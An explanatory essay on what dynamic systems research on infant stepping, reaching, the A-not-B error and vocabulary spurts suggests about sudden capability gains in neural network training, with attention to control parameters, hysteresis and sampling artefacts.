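# What dynamic systems research on child development suggests about sudden capability gains in neural network training

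## Dynamic systems ideas about development and how neural networks are trained

Dynamic systems theory, an approach in developmental psychology, explains new skills in infants and children as changes of pattern in a system of many interacting parts. Psychologists took its concepts from physics and mathematics and, from the 1980s on, applied them first to how babies move and then to how children think. Artificial neural networks are computer programs that acquire their abilities through training, which adjusts the program's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, a little at a time until its outputs fit a set of examples.

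Children and neural networks both change in small steps, and both sometimes show a new ability suddenly. A baby who could only crawl last month may now walk, and a language model that was guessing at one type of problem may start getting it right within a short stretch of training. Dynamic systems theory, which psychologists worked out for children, might help explain what happens in networks because both fields borrowed heavily from the same physics, but two curves can have the same shape for quite different reasons.

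### Many parts and no plan

Esther Thelen and Linda Smith begin *Dynamic Systems Theories* with the old puzzle of where anything new in development comes from. If the plan for walking is in the genes, something has to read it and decide when to act on it, and if it is in the environment, something has to pick out the right parts. Either way, the plan already existed and nothing new has developed. They propose instead that development is self-organising, meaning that order arises from the interaction of the parts without any part holding a blueprint. They compare behaviour to a mountain stream, whose ripples and whirlpools last for days although nobody designed them. These patterns come from the rate of flow, the shape of the bed and the recent weather, which in turn depend partly on the geology that set the slope. A small stone dropped into a pool changes nothing, but a large enough one splits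 the stream in two.

The stream also illustrates what Thelen and Smith mean by nested timescales, which in their account run from milliseconds to years. A single reach for a toy takes about a second, but it changes the infant slightly, and the next reach starts from that changed state. Over months, these changes add up to what an observer calls development. Thelen and Smith therefore draw no line between learning something in an afternoon and developing over a year.

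Behaviour can therefore change suddenly even when its causes change gradually. Someone walking up a hill that gradually steepens will adjust their stride gradually, until at some point a slightly steeper slope makes them climb on all fours. Thelen and Smith call the slope a control parameter, a quantity whose gradual change can push a system from one stable pattern to another. The slope does not specify how the person should climb. Similarly, on Thelen's account, the growing weight of a baby's legs is enough to end the stepping movements that newborns make. To detect the change of pattern, a researcher needs a collective variable, which physicists call an order parameter. This is a single measure that summarises the system's current pattern, such as how regularly the legs alternate.

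### A ball in a landscape whose valleys change shape

Both fields still use a picture drawn by the biologist C. H. Waddington. In his "epigenetic landscape" of 1957, a ball rolls down a hillside of branching valleys, and its path represents how one part of an embryo becomes muscle, bone or some other tissue. A valley is an attractor, a state to which the system returns after small disturbances, and the deeper the valley, the harder the ball is to dislodge. *Theory of cell fate* describes this picture mathematically as steepest descent on a surface whose shape depends on interactions between genes. According to *Quantifying cell transitions in C. elegans with data-fitted landscape models*, a cell can change its fate only if the barrier between two valleys disappears, and chemical signals remove the barrier by altering the surface.

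A small equation shows how that works. Let x be the collective variable and c the control parameter, and let the height of the landscape be

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − cx.

The ball rolls downhill at a speed equal to the slope, so dx/dt = x − x³ + c. When c is 0, there are two equally deep valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a hill between them. Raising c tilts the landscape to the right and makes the left-hand valley shallower, until it vanishes at c ≈ 0.385. As c gradually rises to that point, a ball resting in the left-hand valley moves only from −1 to about −0.58. When the valley vanishes, the ball rolls all the way to about 1.15, even though c is still changing gradually.

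This example illustrates most of the theory's terms. If c is lowered again, the ball stays on the right until c reaches about −0.385. The system therefore switches at a different value of c when c is falling than when it is rising, which is called hysteresis. Between those two values, the ball's position depends on the system's past. If many such systems are measured at once, some with the ball on the left and some with it on the right, the scores will cluster around two values with few in between. This pattern is called bimodality, and children's scores can show it when most of a group get either all or none of a set of problems right.

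There is also a warning before the jump, because the valley floor flattens and a nudged ball returns more slowly. At c = 0.38, just short of the jump, the ball takes roughly ten times as long to settle in the left-hand valley as it did at c = 0. This slower recovery from disturbance when a stable state is about to lose its stability is called critical slowing down. The flatter floor also lets random jostling move the ball about more.

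Both signs appear in people. In experiments that Thelen and Smith describe, Scott Kelso and colleagues asked adults to move their two index fingers in alternation, one bending while the other straightened, at increasing speed. At some speed most people slipped into moving both fingers together. Their timing varied little until just before the switch, then became erratic, then steadied in the new pattern. When the experimenters gave a finger a small tug, people had more trouble recovering the closer they were to switching. Infant development is harder to study this way, because these adults were making a simple rhythmic movement over seconds and the experimenter could set the control parameter.

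### Training a network

A network's internal numbers are its parameters, or weights, and training changes them so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's error. For a language model, which predicts the next word or piece of a word, the usual loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one hundredth costs 4.6. Gradient descent works out in which direction a tiny change of all the weights would lower the loss fastest, and takes a short step that way:

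new weights = old weights − (learning rate × slope of the loss).

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the path noisy. Researchers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and can later test each one to see how the network performed at that point. A random seed is the number that fixes a run's random starting weights and the order of its data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds are roughly the closest equivalent in this field to two children with the same upbringing.

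The update rule has the same form as the equation for the ball. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) view training as a noisy dynamical system with the loss as its landscape, and they cite Waddington in their paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

In Waddington's picture, as Thelen and Smith use it, the landscape changes shape and carries the ball with it. In ordinary training, however, the data and the loss function stay the same, so the landscape is fixed and only the ball moves, through as many dimensions as there are weights (about 3 million in Hoogland and colleagues' small language model). A sudden gain might then mean only that the ball has crossed a long, nearly flat stretch and reached a drop, which does not require any valley to vanish. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) notes that networks often show this pattern, with long plateaus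 in the loss followed by sharp falls as a new capability appears. Training time is also an awkward control parameter, because an experimenter can raise and then lower the learning rate to look for hysteresis but cannot run training backwards.

Two kinds of sudden gain recur in this literature. One is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later, often abruptly.

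An emergent ability is one that seems absent in smaller or less trained models and present in larger or more trained ones. Whether it seems absent depends partly on the measure, since a poorly chosen measure can hide a real transition or create the appearance of one.

### Three horizontal axes

Researchers plot sudden capability gains against training time, model size or amount of data, and readers easily confuse these axes. Training time is measured in the steps of a single run, so it is the only axis that tracks one network as it changes, much as weekly visits let a psychologist track one child. Model size is measured in weights, and each point on that axis is a different network trained from scratch. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the Pythia family, 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights,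 all trained in the same way. A jump between the Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million weights is a difference between separate networks, not a change in one network during its development.

Amount of data means the number of different examples available. If a network trains on new text at every step, training time and the amount of data increase together. If it trains repeatedly on one small set, as in grokking experiments, only training time increases. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, gives an example of an abrupt change that depends on the amount of data and not on training time. The task is to sort items into two classes using 100 features. Ninety-nine are pure noise, and the hundredth gives the answer exactly but on a tiny scale. The error rate of a simple linear classifier changes abruptly at 100 examples, when the number of examples equals the number of features.

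Hoogland and colleagues rely on mathematics that describes what happens as the number of examples grows. They acknowledge that applying it to the steps of a training run is an analogy.

### What counts as a phase transition

Arnold and colleagues explain that in physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale behaviour of a system with very many interacting parts. The standard example is water, whose density, the order parameter, jumps at the boiling point. In their work on language models, they use the term more loosely for any sudden shift in the kind of behaviour a system shows as a control parameter varies, and they count training time as a control parameter. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) traces how these terms moved from physics to machine learning. Training time, learning rate or model scale replaces temperature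 as the control parameter, and accuracy replaces magnetisation as the order parameter.

In the strict sense, a phase transition must become sharper in some limit (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*), so a steep curve alone is not enough. For example, a small cluster of molecules changes state over a range of temperatures. This range narrows as the cluster grows, and the change becomes a true break only in an infinitely large system. Researchers can try something similar with neural networks by making them wider or giving them larger problems and checking whether the step gets steeper. This test isn't possible with children, and Thelen and Smith use the looser sense when they call the change from walking to climbing a phase transition.

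The ball's jump is also a phase transition only in the looser sense. It is a real discontinuity, of the kind mathematicians call a bifurcation, but the system has one variable rather than many parts. So evidence that an ability arrives in a real jump does not by itself show a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

### One theory or two

Long before large language models existed, psychologists argued over how these ideas relate to connectionism, the school that models thinking and learning with small artificial neural networks. In *Connectionism and dynamic systems* (2003), Thelen and Elizabeth Bates, a connectionist who studied how children acquire language, concluded that the two approaches are the same theory with different methods and goals. They charted six theories of development, from Chomsky's to their own, on points such as the roles of experience, the body and mental representation.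 Connectionism and dynamic systems differ on three points in the chart, and two of those differences are marked as gone after 1994. The remaining difference is over the bodily basis of thought, which dynamic systems theorists stress and connectionists had mostly left aside.

They admit that the chart is rough and that neither of them had ever run a simulation. Their mathematical argument is better. A nonlinear network is itself a nonlinear dynamical system, so it can change suddenly after some quantity changes gradually, just as a horse that speeds up goes from a walk to a trot. This is correct, but it shows only that a network can jump because a stable state has lost its stability, not whether a particular jump happened that way.

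Spencer and Schöner (2003), in *Bridging the representational gap in the dynamic systems approach to development*, listed differences between the dynamic systems and connectionist approaches but expected them largely to disappear within 20 years. Dynamic systems researchers put stability at the centre and treat variable performance as evidence about it, while connectionists had little to say about how states become unstable. Dynamic systems models also stay closer to sensing and moving. Connectionists had the advantage on learning, and Spencer and Schöner conceded that dynamic systems researchers had no coherent account of the slow timescales of development. That gap bears directly on neural network training, which is all slow change. The theory is most exact for a reach or a finger movement, and much less so for the months over which a child acquires a skill.

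A later chapter by Thomas, McClelland and colleagues, *Dynamical and Connectionist Approaches to Development*, is closer to the view of Thelen and Bates. They think the similarities between the two approaches far outweigh the differences, and that much of the disagreement arose because researchers on each side simplified different things and then mistook the other side's simplifications for matters of principle. They point out that when both sides modelled the same infant behaviour, the models were much alike. They also credit both sides with showing that continuous underlying change can produce fairly sudden, stage-like changes in behaviour. This is no longer disputed, but it doesn't establish which continuous change is responsible in any given case.

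### Mathematics, test or likeness

An idea about child development can apply to neural networks in three ways, which deserve different amounts of trust. The most demanding is mathematical, which requires that the same equations describe both systems and that their predictions hold in both. Describing both systems as descending a landscape is only a start, because the landscapes may differ in every respect that matters.

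A dynamic systems idea about development carries over to neural networks as a test when a procedure invented for one system gives a meaningful answer in the other. Waddington suggested finding the shape of a system's landscape by altering the system slightly in many ways and observing which changes it resists and how fast it recovers. Anyone with a saved checkpoint can do this to a network, regardless of their views on child development. Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed a set of observable signs of discontinuous change in child development, called catastrophe flags, which carry over in the same way.

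The remaining possibility is that the comparison is only a likeness. The same words fit both cases and suggest where to look, but they predict nothing definite. Dynamic systems theory has this problem within developmental research too. Spencer and Schöner grant that developmental researchers typically apply its ideas in a purely conceptual or metaphorical way, and *Parental Perspectives and Infant Motor Development* reports the complaint that the theory is vague about what its systems are and what causes them to change. Still, a likeness can lead to useful research. Infants who have found a toy several times in one place will often search there again even after watching someone hide it in another. Thelen, Smith and their colleagues first explained this error in words alone, as a matter of stability and recent history. In 2001 Thelen, Schöner and others put the explanation into equations,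 and both versions led to new experiments.

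## Experiments on infants' stepping and reaching

Newborns often take steps if an adult holds them upright with their feet on a table. The steps become hard to elicit at about two months and return at 8 to 10 months, when infants start walking with support. *Early Gait Development in Human Infants* (Teulier, Lee and Ulrich, 2015) reports that 70 to 84% of healthy newborns make stepping movements, but only 25% step with the right and left legs in sequence.

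Researchers used to explain this as a spinal reflex that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, suppresses as it matures. They had some reason to think stepping doesn't need the cortex, since infants born without most of their brain also step, as the review *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity* notes.

### The heavy-legs experiments

In 1982 Thelen and Fisher noticed that babies who had stopped stepping still kicked when they lay on their backs. The joint movements and muscle activity look the same in kicks and steps, so if a maturing cortex were suppressing stepping, it would have to suppress a movement in one posture and spare it in the other. Gravity, however, makes legs harder to lift when a baby is upright. Babies also gain weight quickly in their first weeks, mostly as fat, and Thelen and Fisher proposed that the babies' legs became too heavy for their muscles.

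*Effects of support surface and optic flow on step-like movements* (Anderson, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2016) summarises the three experiments with which Thelen, Fisher and Ridley-Johnson tested this idea in 1984. In one, infants' gains in weight and in weight for length between two and four weeks of age predicted how much their stepping had declined by the end of that period. In another, they attached weights to the legs of four-week-olds, who then stepped significantly less. In the third, they held infants with their legs in a tank of water, which bears some of the legs' weight, and the infants stepped significantly more.

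The correlation with growth could have many causes, but the other two results are hard to explain by brain maturation, because the cortex does not mature or revert in the time it takes to lower a baby into a tank. The nervous system must still have been able to produce the steps. Thelen and her colleagues concluded that one slowly changing control parameter, leg weight relative to strength, had hidden an ability that infants never lost. The experiments are evidence about what makes stepping disappear, but comparing loaded legs with unloaded ones does not establish whether it stops abruptly at some weight or declines gradually. The theory's claim of a sudden change of pattern therefore needs other evidence.

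Zelazo and colleagues found in 1972 that newborns who practised stepping every day kept stepping and walked earlier. They thought practice had brought a reflex under the babies' intentional control, but stronger legs would also explain the result.

### Stepping on a treadmill

Thelen also held infants over a small motorised treadmill. In 1986 she reported that seven-month-olds, who do not normally step, readily alternated their legs on the moving belt. Thelen and Ulrich then followed infants through the first year. At one to two months the infants took few steps on the treadmill, and at least 40% of those used only one leg or both legs together. From three or four months they stepped more often and alternated more, and by six or seven months they alternated most of the time. Coordination therefore improved for months while ordinary stepping was absent. As each infant progressed, the muscles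 that straighten the leg and steady the hip also grew stronger.

Infants adapted their stepping to the treadmill's movement. They kept stepping when the belt ran faster or slower, or when their legs were on separate belts moving at different speeds, and they stepped backwards when it reversed. Barbu-Roth, Siekerman and colleagues report in *Can Optic Flow Further Stimulate Treadmill-Elicited Stepping in Newborns?* that even three-day-olds take more forward steps on a moving belt than on a still one.

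The treadmill helps produce the steps by pulling the standing leg backwards, which stretches the front of the hip and triggers the forward swing. An adult keeps the infant balanced. A seven-month-old who makes stepping movements on the treadmill has many of the components of walking but cannot yet walk.

### Stepping in the air

In 2015, Marianne Barbu-Roth and others reported evidence against the heavy-legs explanation. In two experiments with 22 two-month-olds each, infants stepped more when an adult held them upright in the air than when their feet touched a surface. A leg too heavy to lift from a surface should also be too heavy to lift in the air. The researchers noticed that many infants' legs collapsed when their feet touched the surface, leaving them unable to start a step.

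Anderson and colleagues repeated the comparison with 18 infants aged 6 to 13 months, nine who could crawl on hands and knees and nine who couldn't. An experimenter held each infant for six one-minute trials, three in the air and three on the floor, over a checkerboard that stayed still, approached or receded. The checkerboard's movement made no significant difference. Averaged across the three checkerboard conditions, the non-crawlers made about 9.6 steps a minute in the air and 3.8 on the floor, while the crawlers made about 11.0 in the air and 9.8 on the floor. Individual counts ranged from 0 to 65.

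The older non-crawlers' legs mostly did not collapse. Instead, these infants pushed both legs hard against the floor and stayed stiffly upright, which helps with standing but makes stepping harder. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest that infants have trouble stepping at two months because their legs give way, and some months later because their legs lock. This is speculative, as they acknowledge, because they did not weigh the infants, and the crawlers were on average two and a half months older, so age could explain the difference between the groups. They also counted any bend and straightening of a leg as a step, whether or not the legs alternated.

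Part of the heavy-legs account still holds. A heavier baby finds it harder to stand on one leg while lifting the other, so weight gain could end stepping by overloading the standing leg. The 1984 experiments cannot separate this effect from the difficulty of lifting a heavier leg, since water supports both legs and added weight loads both. Franchak and Adolph (2024), in *An update of the development of motor behavior*, cite both the difficulty of lifting heavy legs against gravity and the difficulty of supporting the body on a single weak leg. The broader inference holds up better than the original mechanism, because stepping in the air is further evidence that two-month-olds can still make the movement and that something about the surface stops them.

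Physical conditions also hide movements before birth. Adolph and Robinson point out in *Motor Development* that vigorous kicks can somersault a 10-week fetus through the fluid in the womb, but the same kicks don't straighten the legs of a 38-week fetus pressed against the womb's wall.

### Four infants learning to reach

Thelen and her colleagues also watched four infants learn to reach for toys, weekly from 3 to 30 weeks of age and every other week after that. Nathan first reached at 12 weeks, Hannah and Justin at 20. Gabriel and Nathan flung their arms and had to calm their movements to get a hand to the toy, whereas Hannah and Justin moved less and had to use more force. By the end of the first year all four reached in fairly straight, smooth paths, but three had gotten worse for a time along the way, which the researchers could see only because they observed the infants so often.

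Reaches were jerkier and less direct in periods when an infant moved faster. Thelen and Smith call speed a control parameter here, with good physical reason, because a fast arm generates forces between its own segments that the infant has to counteract. But nobody changed the infants' speed, so the evidence that it affects reaching is only a correlation. The evidence that leg load affects stepping is stronger because the weights and the water tank changed the load directly.

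### The A-not-B error

The theory's best-developed example is an error Jean Piaget described, in which infants search for an object in its old hiding place. An experimenter lets the infant find a toy under a lid at place A several times, then hides it at place B while the infant watches. Infants of 8 to 10 months tend to reach back to A if they have to wait a few seconds. By 12 months they reach to B.

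Piaget thought that younger infants do not yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. Later researchers pointed to changes in infants' representation of space, prefrontal cortex, ability to inhibit an old response, understanding of the task, or strength of memory for the hidden toy. Thelen and Smith see merit in all these ideas but argue that none explains the full pattern of results, and they offer the dynamic field model of 2001 as an alternative.

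The model starts with a row of points, one for each direction in which the infant could reach. Each point x has an activation u, which represents how far the infant has prepared a reach in that direction. The activation follows an equation that Shun-ichi Amari analysed in 1977:

τ du(x,t)/dt = −u(x,t) + h + S(x,t) + ∫ w(x − x′) f(u(x′,t)) dx′.

The first two terms make activation decay to a resting level h, at a speed set by τ. S is the sum of the inputs, from what the infant sees and from past reaches. The integral is the influence of the points on one another, where w is positive for near neighbours and negative for distant ones. The function f is close to zero below a threshold, so points have almost no influence until they are active enough. Schöner, in *Dynamical Systems Thinking*, goes through a typical session:

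1. The two lids are visible and weakly activate A and B.
2. The experimenter waves a lid and hides the toy at A, which gives A a strong, brief input.
3. The experimenter pushes the box within reach. This raises activation everywhere, and A crosses the threshold first. Its neighbours reinforce it, and it suppresses the rest of the field. The infant reaches to A.
4. The reach leaves a memory trace, which acts as an extra input at A on later trials.
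5. The experimenter hides the toy at B. Activation at B is high at first but fades during the delay, while the trace at A remains. If B has dropped below A when the box arrives, the infant reaches to A.

The more earlier reaches there have been to A, the shorter the delay needed for A to overtake B, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that hiding an object at B leaves an activation of 1 that decays with a time constant of 3 seconds, and that a few reaches have left a trace of 0.3 at A. If we ignore the interaction between points, the activation at B stays above the trace at A for 3 × ln(1/0.3), or about 3.6 seconds. If more reaches raise the trace to 0.5, that time falls to about 2.1 seconds.

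To simulate an older infant, the modellers raise the resting level h. Activation at B can then stay above the threshold after the toy disappears, because neighbouring points in the field support it, and the trace at A no longer determines the reach. As h rises gradually, the memory of B goes from always fading to being able to sustain itself. Mathematically, this is the same kind of jump that the ball made when its valley vanished. The field also shows hysteresis, since maintaining a peak takes less input than starting one.

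### Making the error come and go

Researchers have varied many parts of the task and found that infants usually reach correctly to B when there is no delay. The error is more likely when infants have reached to A more times or when less attention is drawn to B. It even occurs without a toy, when the experimenter only draws attention to one lid and then to the other. Piaget's explanation does not easily fit this result, because there is no hidden object for the infant to misunderstand.

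In another manipulation, infants sat for the A trials and an adult stood them up for the B trial. In a third, experimenters put weights on the infants' wrists for the A trials and took them off for the B trial, or the reverse. In both cases, infants who would normally make the error searched correctly, as if they were two or three months older. Thelen and Smith conclude that infants store the relevant memory in terms of how the reach felt.

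These results also fit other theories. If infants err because they cannot inhibit a habit, standing them up may weaken the habit and leave less to inhibit. The results also don't follow from the simple field model alone, because its only dimension is the direction of the reach. The modellers have to assume as well that a change of posture or arm weight weakens the old trace.

In a connectionist model that Yuko Munakata and colleagues proposed in 1997, habits are stored in the connections between units, and the memory of the latest hiding place depends on units keeping one another active. Schöner considers this largely equivalent to the field model, but a disagreement remains about what the infant knows. In Munakata's account, an infant may have a representation of the hidden toy that is too weak to guide a reach, whereas Thelen and Smith deny that knowing where the toy is can be separated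 from the process of acting on it. Changing the delay or the number of reaches won't settle this, because both models predict much the same errors.

The error also doesn't stop at a fixed age. When experimenters bury a toy in a sandbox, which has no lids to mark the hiding places, two-year-olds dig at A after a 10-second delay, and four-year-olds still search too close to A. Thelen and Smith argue that no single cause can separate 10-month-olds from 12-month-olds, because so many things affect whether the error occurs. This doesn't follow, because many factors can affect a behaviour while only one of them changes much between two ages. Their own model produces the age difference by raising only the parameter h.

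### From a metaphor to equations

Schöner, who helped build the field model, severely criticises the looser versions of the theory. Developmental researchers often say that skills "self-organise" in a landscape of valleys. Schöner calls this picture fuzzy because it does not specify whether all behaviours lie in one landscape, how a child selects one of them, or how the surroundings reshape the valleys within seconds. It also does not explain why learning a new skill does not erase an old one.

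A theory of development, even a mathematical one, has to use terms that connect to what researchers can observe and change. Biologists have had equations for how patterns form in embryos since Alan Turing's work in 1952, but Schöner thinks these equations had little influence on experiments because they described quantities that experimenters were not measuring.

Schöner replies with the field model, in which each input corresponds to something an experimenter can alter, such as the delay or the number of earlier reaches. The activation field also has a counterpart in the brain. Each neuron in a monkey's motor cortex fires most for one direction of hand movement, but it also responds to so many other directions that about half of the neurons are active for any given direction. When researchers combine the responses of about 100 of these neurons, the result has a single peak at the direction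 in which the animal is preparing to move.

The field equations are a real advance over the valley metaphor, but they do not explain slow change and therefore do not describe a training run. The modeller still represents the change from 10 to 12 months of age by adjusting a number, although Thelen and Smith suggest that crawling, handling objects or practice at the task might raise it.

### When a missing behaviour means a missing ability

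The experimental method applies to neural networks more easily than the equations do. Researchers change one component that might be holding a behaviour back and see whether the behaviour appears at once. If it does, its earlier absence didn't prove that the infant lacked the ability. The same reasoning applies to abilities that a network has but does not show on a standard test.

Piaget concluded that preschoolers who are told that a blue rod is longer than a green one, and the green one longer than a yellow one, cannot work out that blue is longer than yellow. In 1971 Bryant and Trabasso drilled preschoolers until they remembered the two facts, and the children could then draw the conclusion. Many psychologists say that in such cases poor memory or clumsy movement hides a competence the child already has. Thelen and Smith reject that description, even though their stepping experiments seem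 to invite it. They argue that memory and attention are part of knowing, and that there is no principled way to decide how much help a test may give before it stops measuring what the child knows.

A more sensitive test can also detect an ability that infants don't have. Renée Baillargeon let infants watch a panel swing back and forth through 180 degrees until they lost interest, then put a block in its path. The infants looked longer when the panel seemed to pass through the block than when it stopped, and Baillargeon inferred that they knew one solid object cannot pass through another. Schöner argues that they looked longer because the apparently impossible event was a stronger stimulus, and notes that the extra looking in the original data depended entirely on the order in which infants saw the events. In a separate experiment with 96 infants aged 16 months, Schöner and others found that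 looking increased when a plain moving figure became bright and gained a smiling face, but not when the bright figure became plain.

Sometimes the child does have something to learn. Nine-month-olds can get a toy out of an opaque box through an opening in the side, but if the box is transparent they reach straight for the toy and hit the plastic. Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave eight-month-olds either transparent or opaque containers to play with at home. A month later, the infants who had been given transparent containers quickly found the opening in a transparent box, while the others still failed. These infants needed weeks of handling transparent containers, whereas the water tank brought back stepping immediately.

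## Growth curves in children and the effect of how they are measured

If Thelen's group had visited their four infants only twice, at two months and at a year, they would have found that none could reach at the first visit and all could at the second. Any claim that a skill arrives suddenly therefore depends on how often researchers observed the children, and developmental psychologists have worked out how much difference the frequency makes.

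### Skills that come and go

In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) had the parents of 11 infants mark on a daily checklist which of 32 motor skills, such as standing for three seconds without support, they had seen that day. Most parents did this for about a year. The checklists produced 261 usable records, each following one skill in one infant. The researchers then deleted days to imitate studies with visits at fixed intervals ranging from 2 to 31 days, and assumed that nothing changed between visits.

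In the full daily records, only 15.7% of the skills appeared once and then stayed. The rest switched between present and absent, 13 times on average and 72 times in one case. One infant stood alone every day after first doing so, while another switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks. With one observation a month, 92.7% of the records looked like clean steps. Even weekly visits, the schedule of some of the most admired studies in the field, made about half of the fluctuating records look like clean steps.

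This happens because a present-or-absent record has only two values. Suppose a skill comes and goes for three weeks and the researcher visits once a month. At most one visit falls within those three weeks, and whether the infant succeeds or fails that day, the record will contain exactly one switch. Monthly sampling also misplaced the onset by 15 days on average, usually too late, and the worst error was 109 days.

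In an earlier study with a similar diary, home visitors agreed with 95 parents on 11 of 12 measures, which makes it less likely that parents missed a skill on some days. Adolph and colleagues also argue that a parent who has just seen a baby stand is more likely to wrongly tick the box the next day than to wrongly leave it blank, which would hide fluctuations.

Their explanation is that infants practise at the limit of their ability. A baby whose balance is gradually improving, but varies from day to day, will pass a three-second test on some days and fail it on others. The cutoff makes gradual improvement look like switching between passing and failing, much as an all-or-nothing score can for a language model. Dynamic systems theory also predicts more variable behaviour near a change of pattern, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations using the diaries. A researcher who visited monthly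 would miss the variability altogether.

### Growth in bursts

Sparse sampling distorts continuous measurements in the opposite direction, making sudden growth look gradual. Michelle Lampl, Johannes Veldhuis and Michael Johnson measured the length of 31 infants, ten weekly, 18 twice a week and three daily. In *Saltation and stasis* (1992), they report that the infants grew in bursts of 0.5 to 2.5 cm, separated by 2 to 63 days with no measurable growth. According to Emory Report, a publication of the university where Lampl taught, researchers who relied on yearly measurements had believed that children never grow more than a millimetre a day.

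If an infant grows 1.5 cm on one day of each month and not at all on the others, monthly measurements will be 1.5 cm apart, and a line drawn through them will suggest steady growth of half a millimetre a day. The line shows the correct total growth but hides the bursts. Adolph and colleagues note that weekly measurements still show some bursts, but make them look fewer and larger than they are.

The review *Interactions between Growth of Muscle and Stature* says it is contentious whether infants grow this way, and Lampl's team measured only three infants daily. Later, Lampl and others implanted sensors in the leg bones of lambs and took a reading every 167 seconds for three weeks. About 90% of the growth happened while the lambs were lying down. This is good evidence that bones can stop and start growing within a day, but it doesn't establish that human infants go for weeks without growing.

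### The vocabulary spurt

Children usually say their first words between 8 and 14 months and know about 300 by their second birthday. According to many textbooks, they learn slowly until they have about 50 words and then switch to a much faster rate. Psychologists have proposed many causes for this vocabulary spurt. The best known is a "naming insight", the realisation that things have names.

Ganger and Brent argued in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt* that the usual tests for a spurt would find one in almost any child. In 1990, for example, Goldfield and Reznick counted a child as having a spurt if the child learned 10 new words in two and a half weeks, and 13 of their 18 children did. But a child whose learning speeds up gradually will also reach that rate eventually, and must reach it to know 60,000 words by age 18.

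Ganger and Brent required a slow stage, a faster stage, and a transition during which the rate of learning rises more steeply than it does within either stage. For each child they plotted y, the number of new words per day, against x, the number of words the child already knew. They then fitted two curves:

logistic: y = a / (1 + e^(−b(x − c)))

quadratic: y = p + qx + rx²

The logistic curve climbs from a low rate to a plateau at a, and is steepest at c words. That point is called an inflection point. The quadratic can rise faster and faster but has no inflection point. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, so neither has an advantage in flexibility. A child counted as having a spurt if c lay between 20 and 90 words and the data were at least 100 times as probable under the logistic curve as under the quadratic. They calculated this ratio as

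(typical error of the quadratic / typical error of the logistic)ⁿ,

where n is the number of data points. With 80 points, the quadratic's error needs to be only about 6% larger for the ratio to reach 100.

They first applied the test to daily diaries kept by parents of twins, using one twin from each of 20 pairs, and found a spurt in four children. Because twins may learn language differently, they also reanalysed data from 17 of Goldfield and Reznick's children and from an earlier diary study of a girl named Keren. One of the 17 had a spurt, and Keren did not. In total, 5 of the 38 children had a spurt, or 7 if borderline cases are included. Counting only nouns did not produce more spurts. When they extended the search to a vocabulary of 150 words in 18 children, they found no spurt that came later than 91 words.

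### Objections to the test

The test did not show that all of the other 33 children learned at a gradually rising rate. For Keren, the logistic curve explained 73.2% of the variation and the quadratic 72.4%, which favours neither. Goldfield and Reznick had counted words at intervals of two and a half weeks, so they had only a few points per child, which made odds of 100 to 1 hard to reach even for a real spurt. For the twins, Ganger and Brent averaged the learning rate over windows of nine words, so neighbouring points share most of their words. The formula treats every point as independent evidence, which makes high odds too easy to reach. The test is therefore much stronger as evidence that researchers had assumed a spurt without showing one than as an estimate of how many children have one.

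Dandurand and Shultz (2011), in *A Fresh Look at Vocabulary Spurts*, objected that Ganger and Brent tried only two curves and allowed each child at most one spurt. They reanalysed the same 20 twins by smoothing each child's vocabulary curve and searching for statistically reliable peaks in its growth rate. Each child had one to six spurts, with an average of three. With less smoothing the average rose to 6.5, so the count depends heavily on how much smoothing the researchers choose.

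Dandurand and Shultz also counted a spurt only if learning slowed down again afterwards, which excludes the lasting change to a faster rate that Ganger and Brent were looking for. Ganger and Brent point out that a trip to the zoo can produce a burst of new animal names without any change in how the child learns. Finding several bursts per child therefore gives little support to the naming insight, which should happen once.

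Gómez Díaz, Fibla and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theories of the vocabulary spurt with monolingual and bilingual infants*, followed 45 infants between 16 and 30 months who were learning English, French or both, and measured their vocabularies on 617 occasions. They found a spurt in at least one kind of vocabulary score in 76% of the infants. This does not contradict Ganger and Brent's figure of 13%, because Gómez Díaz and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to vocabulary scores, whereas Ganger and Brent fitted it to the rate of learning. An S-shaped vocabulary curve means only that learning sped up and later slowed down. A checklist with a fixed number of words can cause the slowing by itself, because a child who already says most of the words has few left to add. Frank, Marchman and colleagues, in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early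 childhood*, also found that a logistic curve fits checklist vocabularies better than a quadratic.

The 2024 study's more informative finding is that infants who heard more of a language had earlier spurts in it, and bilingual infants were less likely to have a spurt in their weaker language. If one insight about naming set off the spurt, it should help in both languages at once. Gómez Díaz and colleagues conclude that their results fit accumulator models better, in which children learn each word by gathering experience with it.

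### Acceleration without a special mechanism

Everyone in this debate agrees that word learning speeds up. McMurray, in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (2007), showed that it must do so under two conditions:

1. The child learns many words in parallel, gathering experience with all of them at once.
2. Few words are easy, and more are moderately hard.

McMurray simulated a child learning 10,000 words. Each word gained one point per time step, and the child knew it once its points reached a threshold set for that word. The thresholds followed a bell curve that peaked at 4,000 points. According to the caption of McMurray's graph, the child learned 1,481 words in the first 2,600 steps and 3,966 in the next 600. The second number looks too high, since a bell curve with that peak and 1,481 words below 2,600 would have only about 1,270 between 2,600 and 3,200. Even with 1,270, the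 learning rate would nearly quadruple.

Calculus makes the reason plain. Let g(t) be the number of words whose threshold is t steps. The vocabulary at time t is the sum of all the words with thresholds up to t:

N(t) = ∫₀ᵗ g(s) ds.

The rate of learning is then g(t), which rises for as long as harder words outnumber easier ones, even though no word gains points any faster than before. The model also combines both kinds of curve, since the child acquires each word in a single step while the total rises smoothly.

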